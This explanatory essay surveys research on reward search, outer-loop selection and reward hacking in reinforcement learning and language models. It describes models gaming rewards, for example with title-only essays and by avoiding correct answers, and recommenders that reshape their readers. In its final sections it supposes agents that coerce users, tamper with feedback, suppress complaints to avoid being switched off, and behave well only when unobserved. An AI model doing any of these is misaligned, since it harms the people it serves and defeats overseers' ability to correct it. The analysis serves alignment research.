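Instructions usually state what to achieve but say little about how. The BIRD researchers hypothesize that language models that design rewards will pursue the score aggressively. They expect the gap between score and naturalness to grow as search methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. *AI Finds A Way* argues from its collected cases that large pretrained models haven't solved reward gaming and can make it much worse.

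BIRD doesn't test the hypothesis. That would require comparing the naturalness of policies from weaker and stronger searches, but the study measured naturalness only once, on a mixture of policies. Its results suggest that running the same search for longer may not add much pressure, since extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. Lee and colleagues' package example fits the exception in the hypothesis, because more search improved the behaviour when the judge also scored how the robot did the task.

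Adding naturalness to *F* is difficult because people disagree about it. On clips that both raters saw, their completion ratings correlated at 0.83 and their naturalness ratings at only 0.54. But on HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one. People may be able to reject absurd behaviour reliably even when they can't agree on a fine ranking of acceptable behaviour.

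Only 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings (15%) had low naturalness ratings. Neither this figure nor the 9 out of 67 on HumanoidBench shows how often a typical search goes wrong, because the researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores. Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the study's purpose, and all the tasks were simulated robot control. The researchers didn't vary the model that wrote the rewards, and its training data may have included these public benchmarks.

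The ratings can't show whether searching made the behaviour better or worse, because every rated clip came from a search and none showed robots trained on hand-written rewards. This limit is more important for the dispute over reward search. There is some indirect evidence from HumanoidBench, where people wrote the reward that the hopping and rocking policies exploited. An agent trained directly on that reward would have had the same loopholes available.

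## An outer loop that changed what the learner was selected for

HumanoidBench's loopholes existed with or without a search, but adding an outer loop can also bring out behaviour that the same written measure did not produce on its own. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this in two tiny test problems and looked for it in a simulated news site. Their setup had the same two levels as a reward search, although its outer loop did not search for a reward.

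Suppose a news site's software predicts which article each visitor will click, and its designers judge it by accuracy. The software can score better by learning more about its readers, or because the readers become easier to predict, for example when the unpredictable ones leave. Krueger and colleagues call this second change auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that a system's own output changes the inputs it later receives. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision warning leads to fewer near-crashes, but the site's designers wanted good predictions about the readers they already had.

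Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two routes. The way the software learns usually keeps it off the second route, because an ordinary update improves the prediction for today's reader without regard to who will visit next week. The incentive to change the readers is then *hidden*, meaning that the behaviour would raise the score but the learner would not learn it even with unlimited capacity and experience. A change to the learning algorithm can *reveal* the incentive, even if the measure stays the same.

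### Population-based training

The change that Krueger and colleagues studied most was population-based training, or PBT. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to tune settings such as the learning rate while training is still going on. In the version used here, it works as follows:

1. Start several learners with different random weights and settings.
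2. Train each one separately for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
3. Score them all.
4. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both weights and settings.
5. Change the settings slightly at random, and return to step 2.

Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the score in step 3 can differ from the objective in step 2, so people can select on the measure they really care about. That score plays the role of *F*. PBT differs from a reward search mainly in that it passes on the learner's weights and settings rather than a reward.

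### A game against one's own past

In the first test problem, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it chose in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Cooperation stands for giving up some accuracy today to get easier readers tomorrow, so it is the *unwanted* behaviour in this test. The inner learner used a policy-gradient algorithm with a discount factor of zero, so each update used only the current round's reward. Without an outer loop, agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

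Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT) to tune the learning rate, and scored each agent only on its reward in the last round of each PBT interval. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. With large populations and short intervals, agents often learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the discount factor had not changed.

A short calculation shows why. If an agent cooperated with probability *q* in the last round and cooperates with probability *p* now, its expected reward is

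$$\mathbb{E}[r] = q - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The inner update takes *q* as given, so it finds that raising *p* lowers the reward, and pushes *p* down. PBT compares whole agents, and an agent whose policy has been steady for a while has *q* = *p*. Its expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which rises with *p*, from −1/2 for an agent that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates. The two levels use the same reward and push the same number in opposite directions. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to push, and larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for it to copy.

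An outer loop that adds up rewards over time can favour cooperation more directly. Over *T* rounds that follow a cooperative one, constant defection earns 1/2 in the first round and −1/2 in each later round, for a total of 1 − *T*/2, while constant cooperation earns 0. Defection therefore earns more when *T* is 1, the two earn the same when *T* is 2, and cooperation earns more when *T* is 3 or higher. When Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, agents learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one round.

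PBT, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too and is receiving the benefit. Their example has five agents that all cooperate until one starts to defect. The agents do no inner learning, and the outer loop replaces one of them per round.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | What PBT then does |
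|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 1 over agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 2 over agent 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 3 over agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 3 over agent 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 3 over agent 2 |

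Krueger and colleagues describe only the first two rounds and write that the cycle then repeats. But under their payoffs the cycle dies out, and all five agents cooperate again from round 6 onward. This makes their point slightly stronger, because defection benefits the defector only until it faces the effects of its own earlier defection.

In the second test problem, the learner predicts two numbers that both average zero, so guessing zero for each minimizes the expected error on the current step. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero on the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the other number's variance, σ², from the next one, so it reduces total error in the long run when σ² is above 0.25. Learners almost never adopted this strategy under ordinary training, but often did under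 PBT with a large population.

Training can reveal such an incentive even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also trained 30 agents on the game this way, using Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, and 10 of them ended up mostly cooperating. An agent usually repeats its last action, so most of the rewards behind its estimate for cooperating come from rounds after it had already cooperated. The effect depended on a cooperative starting state and an artificial first memory of defecting and doing badly. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect.

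### The simulated news site

The news simulation has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Showing an article to a type of reader increases that type's interest in similar articles. It also changes the type's loyalty to the site by 0.03 times its interest in the article shown. The chance that the next reader is of a given type is proportional to *e* raised to that type's loyalty. If a type has an interest of 0.5 in what it sees, 100 visits add 1.5 to its loyalty, which makes it about 4.5 times as common as before, relative to a type whose loyalty hasn't changed.

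Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the readers, and repeated this 20 times with and without PBT. PBT compared accuracy every ten steps and copied the best networks without tuning any settings. Accuracy rose faster with PBT, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. One type of reader typically took over the site within a few hundred steps.

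Faster change could be a side effect of faster learning, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with more change in the readers above 60% accuracy and less change below it. This is weaker evidence than the game provides, because a recommender whose readers happened to narrow early will score well and get copied, whether or not its weights caused the narrowing. The pattern also appeared only in simulations where the reader types started out about equally common and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

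### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. In the game, an agent then inherits another agent's previous choice. An agent that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the gain of 1 goes to a rival, so the cooperator is less likely to survive the next comparison.

This reduced unwanted behaviour in both test problems to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with very short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating.

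On the news site, context swapping failed. It did not significantly affect how much readers changed under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues believe it is unsuitable there because the copies drift apart, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in the next. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which would be hard to guarantee with real readers who share articles.

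An alternative is to measure the change in people and penalise it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of users' past behaviour to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change their preferences. The model's estimates worked well in simulations. The designer still has to define which shifts are safe, for example those that would have happened without the recommender, and that definition becomes part of *F*.

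### Later evidence on outer loops

These experiments are from 2020 and used very small learners, one of them with a single parameter. Later work supports the general mechanism but raises doubts about its strength.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, found that ordinary retraining can have the same effect. Suppose a recommender predicts how long a user's whole session will last after each possible video, and always shows the video with the highest prediction. It chooses one video at a time without planning ahead, but its predictions come from sessions that its own later choices shaped. If its owners repeatedly deploy it, collect new data and retrain it, each round works like one step of a standard reinforcement learning method. With accurate enough predictions, the system converges on the policy that is best over the long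 term. Carroll and colleagues note that predictions are often poor, users change for other reasons, and real sites also filter and reorder recommendations, all of which may weaken the effect.

Short-sightedness gives less protection than the game suggests. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and erodes trust later, so a short-sighted recommender will choose it and a far-sighted one may not. Extending the objective's time horizon can remove one kind of harmful influence and make another worthwhile for the recommender.

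There are doubts about how strongly an outer loop selects. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training could produce deceptive AI systems, discusses Krueger and colleagues' results and an imaginary case in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and only the agent that does best in the final game survives. That would create some pressure to sacrifice earlier games for the last one, but the report suggests that such outer loops may select much more weakly than the gradient updates inside them. Population-based training can also be short-sighted. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), its greedy selection can lead to low performance later in training, whereas a good hand-tuned schedule would have kept the learning rate high for longer.

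*The Good Shepherd* (2022) uses this mechanism on purpose, with an outer loop that trains agents to influence how other players learn. In simple environments, these agents also succeeded in steering human players. *MONA* (2025) instead proposes training an agent only on immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how each action improves future prospects, so that the agent has no reason to learn long-term strategies the overseer doesn't understand. If a developer trained many such agents and kept the ones with the best long-term results, that selection could bring back some of the pressure the method is meant to remove.

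### From selecting learners to selecting rewards

Krueger and colleagues say PBT has unusually strong control over what a learner becomes because it acts directly on the weights and does so many times during one training run. A search like Eureka does neither. It trains new agents on each candidate reward in a simulator that resets, so an agent can't make its later tests easier by changing the world.

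The risk returns if the world persists and *F* covers an agent's whole lifetime, as it did for the reward network in Zheng and colleagues' study. In the same game, with the same short-sighted learner and *F* equal to the total payoff over 100 rounds, an agent trained on the payoff itself learns to defect, and *F* ends up near −50. An agent rewarded 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting learns to cooperate, and *F* ends up near 0. A search would keep the second reward. No weights pass between agents and the discount factor is still zero, but this reward immediately reinforces an action whose benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues didn't run this experiment, but the outcome follows from their payoffs if the agent learns quickly.

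A designer wants this in a gridworld with hidden objects because it teaches the agent to explore. With human readers, it would reward the agent for making them more predictable. A person could spot that reward in a table of two numbers, but probably not in a recurrent network.

The relocation argument is about mistakes in what people write, and nobody wrote a new one here. *F* had always overrated the cooperative policy, but the short-sighted learner never reached it. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, described meta-learning, in which an outer loop shapes how a learner learns, as able to "create" a hidden incentive, while the 2020 paper says that it "reveals" one. The later wording fits the game better, since the payoffs always favoured cooperation in the long run. Still, the learner's short-sightedness had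 prevented behaviour that the specification failed to rule out, and the designer could not have learned from reading *F* that the outer loop would remove this protection.

PBT scored a single round and still favoured cooperation, so making *F* cover a shorter period isn't enough to restore the protection. Scoring every agent on inputs it could not have influenced would help more. In the game, that means giving all agents the same previous choice before the scored round. *q* is then equal for all of them, and the agent that defects most gets the highest score. A news site could similarly test each recommender on the same reader records from before its deployment. However, such records go out of date and give little evidence of how readers would respond to articles the old system never showed them.

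## Searched and revised rewards for language models

When reinforcement learning trains a language model, the agent's situation is a prompt and its action is the response it writes. The training reward *R* scores that response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers usually obtain the score. The standard source is a reward model that has learned from people's choices which of two responses they would prefer. Training then tends to seek out responses that the reward model overrates, so developers usually maximise

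$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *r* is the score for response *y* to prompt *x*. The second term measures how far the model π has moved from its starting version, and τ sets the price of moving.

Rewards can also come from a rubric, a list of written criteria that a second language model, the judge, applies to each response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics for tasks whose answers are hard to verify. In the simple version that *RubricArmor* (2026) describes, the judge marks each criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is the share passed. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly. Liu and colleagues note that such checks capture only a narrow part of quality, leaving out tone, safety and helpfulness.

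Some methods add a second level that adjusts the reward model, rubric or checking program based on the results of training. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) used gradients to adjust a reward model until language models trained on it agreed with people's recorded preferences. *F* was the fit to those preferences. Later methods revise rubrics or code, and many replace the human data with another model's evaluations.

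### A judge whose rubric keeps changing

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, proposed Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), in which one language model rewrites another's rubric while training is under way. Their main task was essay writing. The writer was a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the judge had 32 or 72 billion. A third model, the rewriter, came in the same two sizes. After every 640 essays, it received a random sample of recent prompts and essays, with the judge's scores and the current rubric, and worked in three steps:

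1. **Analysis.** For each sampled essay, it assessed whether the score was right and what the rubric had missed.
2. **Refinement.** It turned each assessment into a full revised rubric, with point values and examples.
3. **Merging.** It combined these versions into one, which the judge used from then on.

One pass through the training data included 40 such revisions.

Kim and colleagues designed this method to catch reward hacking. In one case, the prompt asked for an essay arguing that the US Drug Enforcement Agency does more harm than good. The writer replied, "I'm ready when you are. Please provide the essay instruction." The judge gave this reply 3 out of 5. The rewriter concluded that it deserved no points and proposed a ten-point criterion for addressing the claim at the required length. The writer also produced essays in Chinese and essays that were only a title, and later revisions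 dealt with those too.

Kim and colleagues set the standard for revisions in instructions they wrote once and used for every task. Under them, the rewriter must look for inflated scores, overlooked criteria and points that don't add up, and insist on strict penalties for severe errors. MPO has no computed score *F*, because it doesn't train writers on competing rubrics and keep the best. It relies on the rewriter's assessment instead. In some runs the rewriter and the judge were the same model, so both could miss the same problems, as in LEARN-Opt.

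### Results against hand-written prompts

Kim and colleagues compared the trained essay-writing models in pairs, with GPT-4o choosing the better essay, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons. Each column below is a separate tournament with an average rating of 1,000, so ratings are comparable only within a column.

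| What the judge worked from | 32B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric revised by MPO (72B rewriter) | 1168 | 1244 |
| Rubric written by experts | 1084 | 706 |
| MPO's short starting prompt, never revised | 984 | 1111 |
| Prompt refined before training with GPT-4o | 970 | 1050 |
| No reinforcement learning | 794 | 889 |

With the smaller judge, MPO's lead over the expert rubric corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. With the larger judge, the expert rubric led to collapse, as the writer learned to produce only a title and often received 4 or 5 out of 5 for it. Two repeat runs also failed, but they used the same random seed, so they add little evidence.

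A tougher comparison used a prompt that some of the same researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs, fixing each kind of gaming as it appeared. Writing models trained with MPO beat those trained with that prompt in about 70% of comparisons with the smaller judge and 59% with the larger. If GPT-4o's choices are a fair guide, one automated run produced better results than long manual trial and error.

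That condition matters because GPT-4o's judgments conflicted with a simpler measure on another task. For summaries of US bills, MPO came first on ROUGE, which counts word overlap with summaries written by people. On the single-word version, it scored 48.0, against 45.9 for the prompt refined with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's judgments favoured the writer trained with that refined prompt, by 1149 to 1079. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours writers trained on criteria it helped to write, but they didn't test this. Word overlap is a crude measure of a summary, so ROUGE could be wrong instead. The suspected bias wouldn't explain MPO's win on essays, because it would have worked against MPO there.

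Tasks with recorded answers avoid this problem. Agreement with the community's verdicts on who was in the wrong in everyday disputes rose from 63.8% with the fixed starting prompt to 68.6% with MPO. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 48.8% to 50.4%, which could be chance with about 5,000 problems.

### What a reader can learn from a rubric

MPO's rubrics are in plain English, and reading them reveals several problems, including a change of goal. The starting prompt told the judge to focus on "discourse", meaning how a text hangs together. The final essay rubric that Kim and colleagues print has nine headings worth 125 points in total, and only two of them, worth 25 points, are mainly about structure and coherence. The rest reward things like evidence, historical context and persuasiveness. These may well be good things to reward, but the goal changed over forty rounds of filling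 gaps without anyone deciding to change it.

The rubric also gives essays with serious factual errors a zero for content, and its example is an essay that calls CEMEX, a cement company, a major sugar producer. That example must have come from one sampled essay, and it stayed in a rubric meant for all essays.

Another run's rubric contradicts itself. An essay that raises counterarguments but refutes them weakly fits the descriptions for both 6 and 0 points out of 10. The contradiction was already there after the first revision, when the rubric used a five-point scale, and the next 39 revisions didn't remove it.

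Kim and colleagues trained on raw points, which began on a scale of 0 to 5. If the gaps between good and bad essays grow in proportion to the point total, a 125-point rubric makes *r* 25 times larger in the training formula, which has the same effect as dividing τ by 25. Each criterion the rewriter added would then also loosen the restraint on the writer.

A person can find all of this by reading, but can't learn that way how the judge will apply the words. The expert rubric ends with a note limiting texts of two or three sentences to 2 points, but the larger judge gave bare titles 4 or 5. Training with the smaller judge and the same rubric produced a good writer. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports stable results across judges of different sizes, so this kind of failure isn't inevitable, but someone who had read only the expert rubric would have expected title-only essays to fail.

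The effect of a new criterion also depends on how it is combined with the others. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a criterion against unsupported statistics may barely lower the score of a response that invents them. With ten equally weighted criteria, a response that fails only that one still gets a reward of 0.9. A separate deduction could be as large as the designer likes. The method therefore revises the scoring rules along with the criteria.

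EvoRS considers a revision every five training steps. It applies several candidate reward systems to the same recent responses and adopts one only if it corrects the current system's fault without disturbing scores that were already reasonable. EvoRS is closer to a search than MPO because its candidates compete, but it chooses among them without giving any of them a separate training run. Three judge models rated the resulting writing models above those from four other methods.

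### Choosing rewards by checked answers

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, ran a full reward search in the style of Eureka. A language model wrote 50 reward programs over five rounds. They added each program to three fixed rewards for format and correct answers, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the sum for 500 steps. *F* was the trained model's score on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard test.

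With only the fixed rewards, the model answered 43.8% of the problems correctly. The best combination of five discovered rewards raised this to 66.0%, and two more training runs with different seeds gave 65.2% and 62.7%. Adding the average program from the first round gave slightly worse results than adding nothing, so much of the improvement came from selecting the better programs. But the final results come from the same 1,319 problems used to select the rewards, so it is unclear how well the rewards would do on new problems.

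Some of the rejected programs show why a search needs an *F*. To discourage copying, one gave −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the model's reasoning and +1 otherwise. The model learned to avoid the right number while reasoning and then guess, and got 5.5% right. Another awarded up to 5 points for correct answers with very brief reasoning. The model stopped reasoning before it had learned to solve anything and got 3.0% right, even though a program that rewards only correct answers looks safe.

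The best single program gave 3 points for reasoning of at least three lines, whatever they contained, which encourages padding. Ahmadi and colleagues found that correct responses had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic, which is evidence against the crudest padding. They acknowledge that subtler tricks could remain.

Their *F* is a good example of how an automatic check can be wrong. They used the F1 score, which combines the number of correct answers (*TP*), wrong answers (*FP*) and responses with no answer between the required tags (*FN*), because they wanted to balance correctness against format. But every problem falls into exactly one of these groups. If *a* is the share of correct answers, then

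$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

This depends only on the accuracy *a* and rises with it. An accuracy of 0.660 gives 0.795, exactly the reported F1. The search therefore ranked rewards by accuracy alone, and a missing answer counted the same as a wrong one.

The tags had a larger effect. A combination of three discovered rewards scored 58.5%, compared with 66.0% for the best combination. When Ahmadi and colleagues also accepted answers outside the tags, the scores were 67.7% and 67.3%, so formatting explained almost all of the difference. They don't report a score that accepts answers outside the tags for the model trained on the fixed rewards, so formatting may also explain part of the headline gain.

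*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model to grade the evidence that a language model extracts from long documents. To correct the reward model as training goes on, the method retrains it on those of its own grades that are consistent with the outcome. This ties the grades to something checkable, though a language model can also reach a right answer from poor evidence.

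### When another model's opinion is the standard

A judge can assess essays and summaries that no program can check, but its errors are harder to find. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language models on one judge's scores and rated the results with a separate reference judge. In one configuration, the trained model earned high ratings even though 94% of its responses opened with the same line. Each response may have been good on its own, and a judge that compares answers to one prompt at a time cannot detect an opening repeated across prompts. Judges of robot videos similarly missed what happened between frames.

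*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* combines the two kinds of standard. A model that writes rubrics gets a reward of 1 if its criteria lead a fixed judge to rank a pair of responses correctly and 0 if not. This check is exact, like an automatic check, but the pairs and their correct order come from the outputs of the model in training, with no human labels. The check is therefore only as good as the rule that decides which response in each pair should win.

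The checkability reply applies much better to automatic checks than to judges. Anyone who reads the GSM8K scoring rule can see that it will fail an answer outside the tags, and can measure the effect by changing one line. Nobody could have found the repeated opening by reading the judge's instructions, because it was visible only when many responses were compared. But a judge can respond to faults that a check's author never listed, as the rewriter did with the missing essay.

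### Correcting one bias and moving the pressure

MPO and similar methods correct faults one after another, and a correction can have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether fixing one flaw in a reward moves optimisation pressure to another. The experiment involved no reward search, since people chose the correction and its strength.

Reward models often favour long responses, so Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length:

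$$\tilde{R} = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \, \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

A token is a word or part of a word. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters four times at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8).

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Correct answers to open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
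| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and the model didn't become significantly more likely to give in when a user disagreed. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy on open questions unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to a link between length and confidence. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a model penalized for length can drop its hedges and keep its score. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because a rise of 0.04 in confidence is small beside a fall of 15 percentage points in accuracy. The length penalty may also have overcorrected, cutting reasoning or detail that the model needed. The experiment didn't hold confidence fixed, so it can't show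 how much each effect contributed.

People often check such corrections by comparing the corrected reward with known good and bad responses from a fixed collection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed this way can reliably distinguish a real improvement from a moved bias or an overcorrection, even for someone who knows the true reward of every response in the collection. They construct four cases that look identical on the collection and differ only in the starting model, and the correction succeeds in some and fails in others. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to train on both the original and the corrected reward, then compare the quality of the resulting responses and the other features that might have shifted.

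None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with that evidence. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them. Twelve others reported better responses after training but didn't track enough side effects, and the remaining 13 didn't measure quality after training.

This favours searches that train a model on every candidate, as Ahmadi and colleagues did, over methods that re-score existing responses. EvoRS uses recent responses, which are better than an old collection, but they come from a model trained on the previous reward and can't show what the new one will encourage. Training on each candidate is not enough, because *F* also has to measure the side effect. A search that scored models on MMLU would have missed the length penalty's side effect, while one that used TriviaQA would have rejected the penalty.

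## A proposal for future agents and the objection to it

The agents in the searches so far trained in simulators or on fixed sets of prompts, so their designers could discard a bad agent and start again. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a two-level reward for agents that would act in the real world and keep learning for years. They argue that training on human data and human ratings can't take AI far beyond what people already know, because raters won't reward a strategy whose value they don't see. They want agents to learn instead from the measurable effects of their actions, such as changes in heart rates, exam results, profits or carbon dioxide levels.

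No single measurement is a good goal for a general assistant, so a neural network would combine several into a reward that suits the user. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might compute a reward from their heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal.

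The user's feedback is therefore *F*, and the network's output is *R*. Suppose the network at first rewards only steps, and the agent nags the user into walks at midnight. The user sleeps badly and complains, and the network gives sleep more weight. Nobody had to decide in advance how many steps an hour of sleep is worth. In everyday cases like this, the proposal has the advantage attributed to reward search in the checkability reply.

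Unlike a search such as Eureka, the proposal has only one agent, which can influence the feedback that shapes its reward. Silver and Sutton present the idea as a sketch, without an algorithm or an experiment.

They argue that such a reward could make agents safer, because people could correct a bad one by trial and error. Their example is the old thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. On a podcast, Silver said that a system which understood people's distress signals would change its mix of goals as soon as its paperclips began to upset them. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers. The chapter also concedes there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

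Both men now have companies that pursue learning from experience. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Silver's company is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

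### Forced and faked feedback

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align such agents, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025). He points out that an agent could raise any of these measurements in ways the user would hate. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to make them sleep longer. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

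The user would presumably complain, but the complaint also has to reach the network as a signal. An agent that can threaten the user or tamper with the signal can turn negative feedback into positive feedback. Distress signals have the same weakness, because an agent could reduce them by changing the people who give them.

A mild version of this appeared in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where recommenders' scores rose as their readers became easier to predict. Byrnes gives no example of an agent coercing its user. He is making a prediction about agents that plan much better than today's.

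One commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that an agent would learn to coerce people, since its early, clumsy attempts would bring negative feedback. Byrnes answered that a chess program learns that losing its queen is bad and still discovers when to sacrifice it. The comparison only partly supports him, because a chess program can lose its queen in millions of practice games without consequence, while a fitness coach can't practise threats without the user noticing. But an agent with a good model of the world might work out what a threat would achieve without trying one, and Silver and Sutton want their agents to plan with such models.

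### If every reward in the class is dangerous

Byrnes interprets the proposal as a search over something like 100 weights on 100 measurements, a space of rewards he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that if every setting of the weights would make a powerful agent dangerous, a cleverer way of choosing between settings doesn't help.

The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is uncertain. Byrnes supports it with examples rather than a proof, and says the 100 weights are his guess at what a vague passage means. The chapter's neural network could use everything that passes between the agent, the user and the environment, which would allow a much larger class of rewards. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists somewhere, but even if this class contains one, *F* would still have to select it.

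The snake pit argument also assumes that the agent pursues each reward indefinitely, whereas Silver expects the reward to change once it causes distress. Rewarding steps alone for a week may do little harm. The argument therefore works only if the agent would do serious damage before the reward changed or would prevent the change.

Byrnes makes the relocation argument more generally, about any learning algorithm placed inside a reward function. He argues that the algorithm changes how an agent can game the reward but doesn't prevent gaming, because someone still has to choose the algorithm's training data and what it optimises. In support, he challenges those who disagree to write down a specific design and offers to explain how an agent could game it, though this doesn't prove the general claim.

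In a later discussion, Byrnes accepted that trial and error may have a role, since the best reward function may have adjustable parameters that nobody can set by theory alone, much as people's innate drives can be too strong or too weak. He still thinks researchers first need a class of reward functions that includes some good ones. Even then, a setting that worked in tests could fail in the real world, for example by producing an AI that is compassionate towards other AIs but indifferent to people.

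### When an agent can plan around correction

Developers already correct rewards by trial and error, which Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop. He expects this to keep working for a while, but argues that it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle to avoid.

A small calculation shows what has to be true for this to happen. Suppose a fitness agent earns 1 point a day for gentle coaching and 3 points a day for pushing the user too hard. After ten days of being pushed, the user complains, and from then on only gentle coaching earns points. Over a year, the agent's options are worth:

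- gentle coaching throughout: 365
- pushing until the complaint, then coaching gently: 30 + 355 = 385
- pushing all year and suppressing the complaint: 3 × 365 = 1,095

If the agent can't suppress the complaint, the user has ten bad days and then a good coach, which is what Silver predicts. Now suppose it can try, and that the user switches it off on day ten if the attempt fails. With a probability *p* of success, trying is worthwhile if

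$$1095\,p + 30\,(1-p) > 385, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The same reward can therefore be corrected with a weak agent but not with a stronger one. The calculation assumes that the agent plans a year ahead and counts all the reward it will receive. An agent that looked only ten days ahead would gain nothing by suppressing the complaint. Byrnes agrees that short-term rewards might help, but using them would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton see as a main attraction of such agents.

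If Byrnes is right, any *F* computed from observed behaviour gives the same score to an agent that coaches well because its reward favours good coaching and to one that coaches well only until it sees a chance to do otherwise. Suppose that of 100 candidate agents, 60 are good, 30 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave only when they expect to get away with it. If *F* eliminates the 30, the share of bad agents falls from 40% to 14%, but *F* can't distinguish the remaining 10 from the good ones.

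Byrnes expects the debugging loop to make this problem harder to notice. An agent might first try to hide its behaviour and fail. Developers would then adjust the training until they saw no more such attempts, and might conclude they had solved the problem. They could test agents with fake opportunities, such as a complaints log that seems unguarded. Byrnes recommends such tests as a check but would not rely on them alone, since a capable agent may tell a test from a real opportunity. His own research is on rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking as well as what it does. He believes human social instincts work this way, but does not yet have a design for an AI.

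### Right reward, wrong goal

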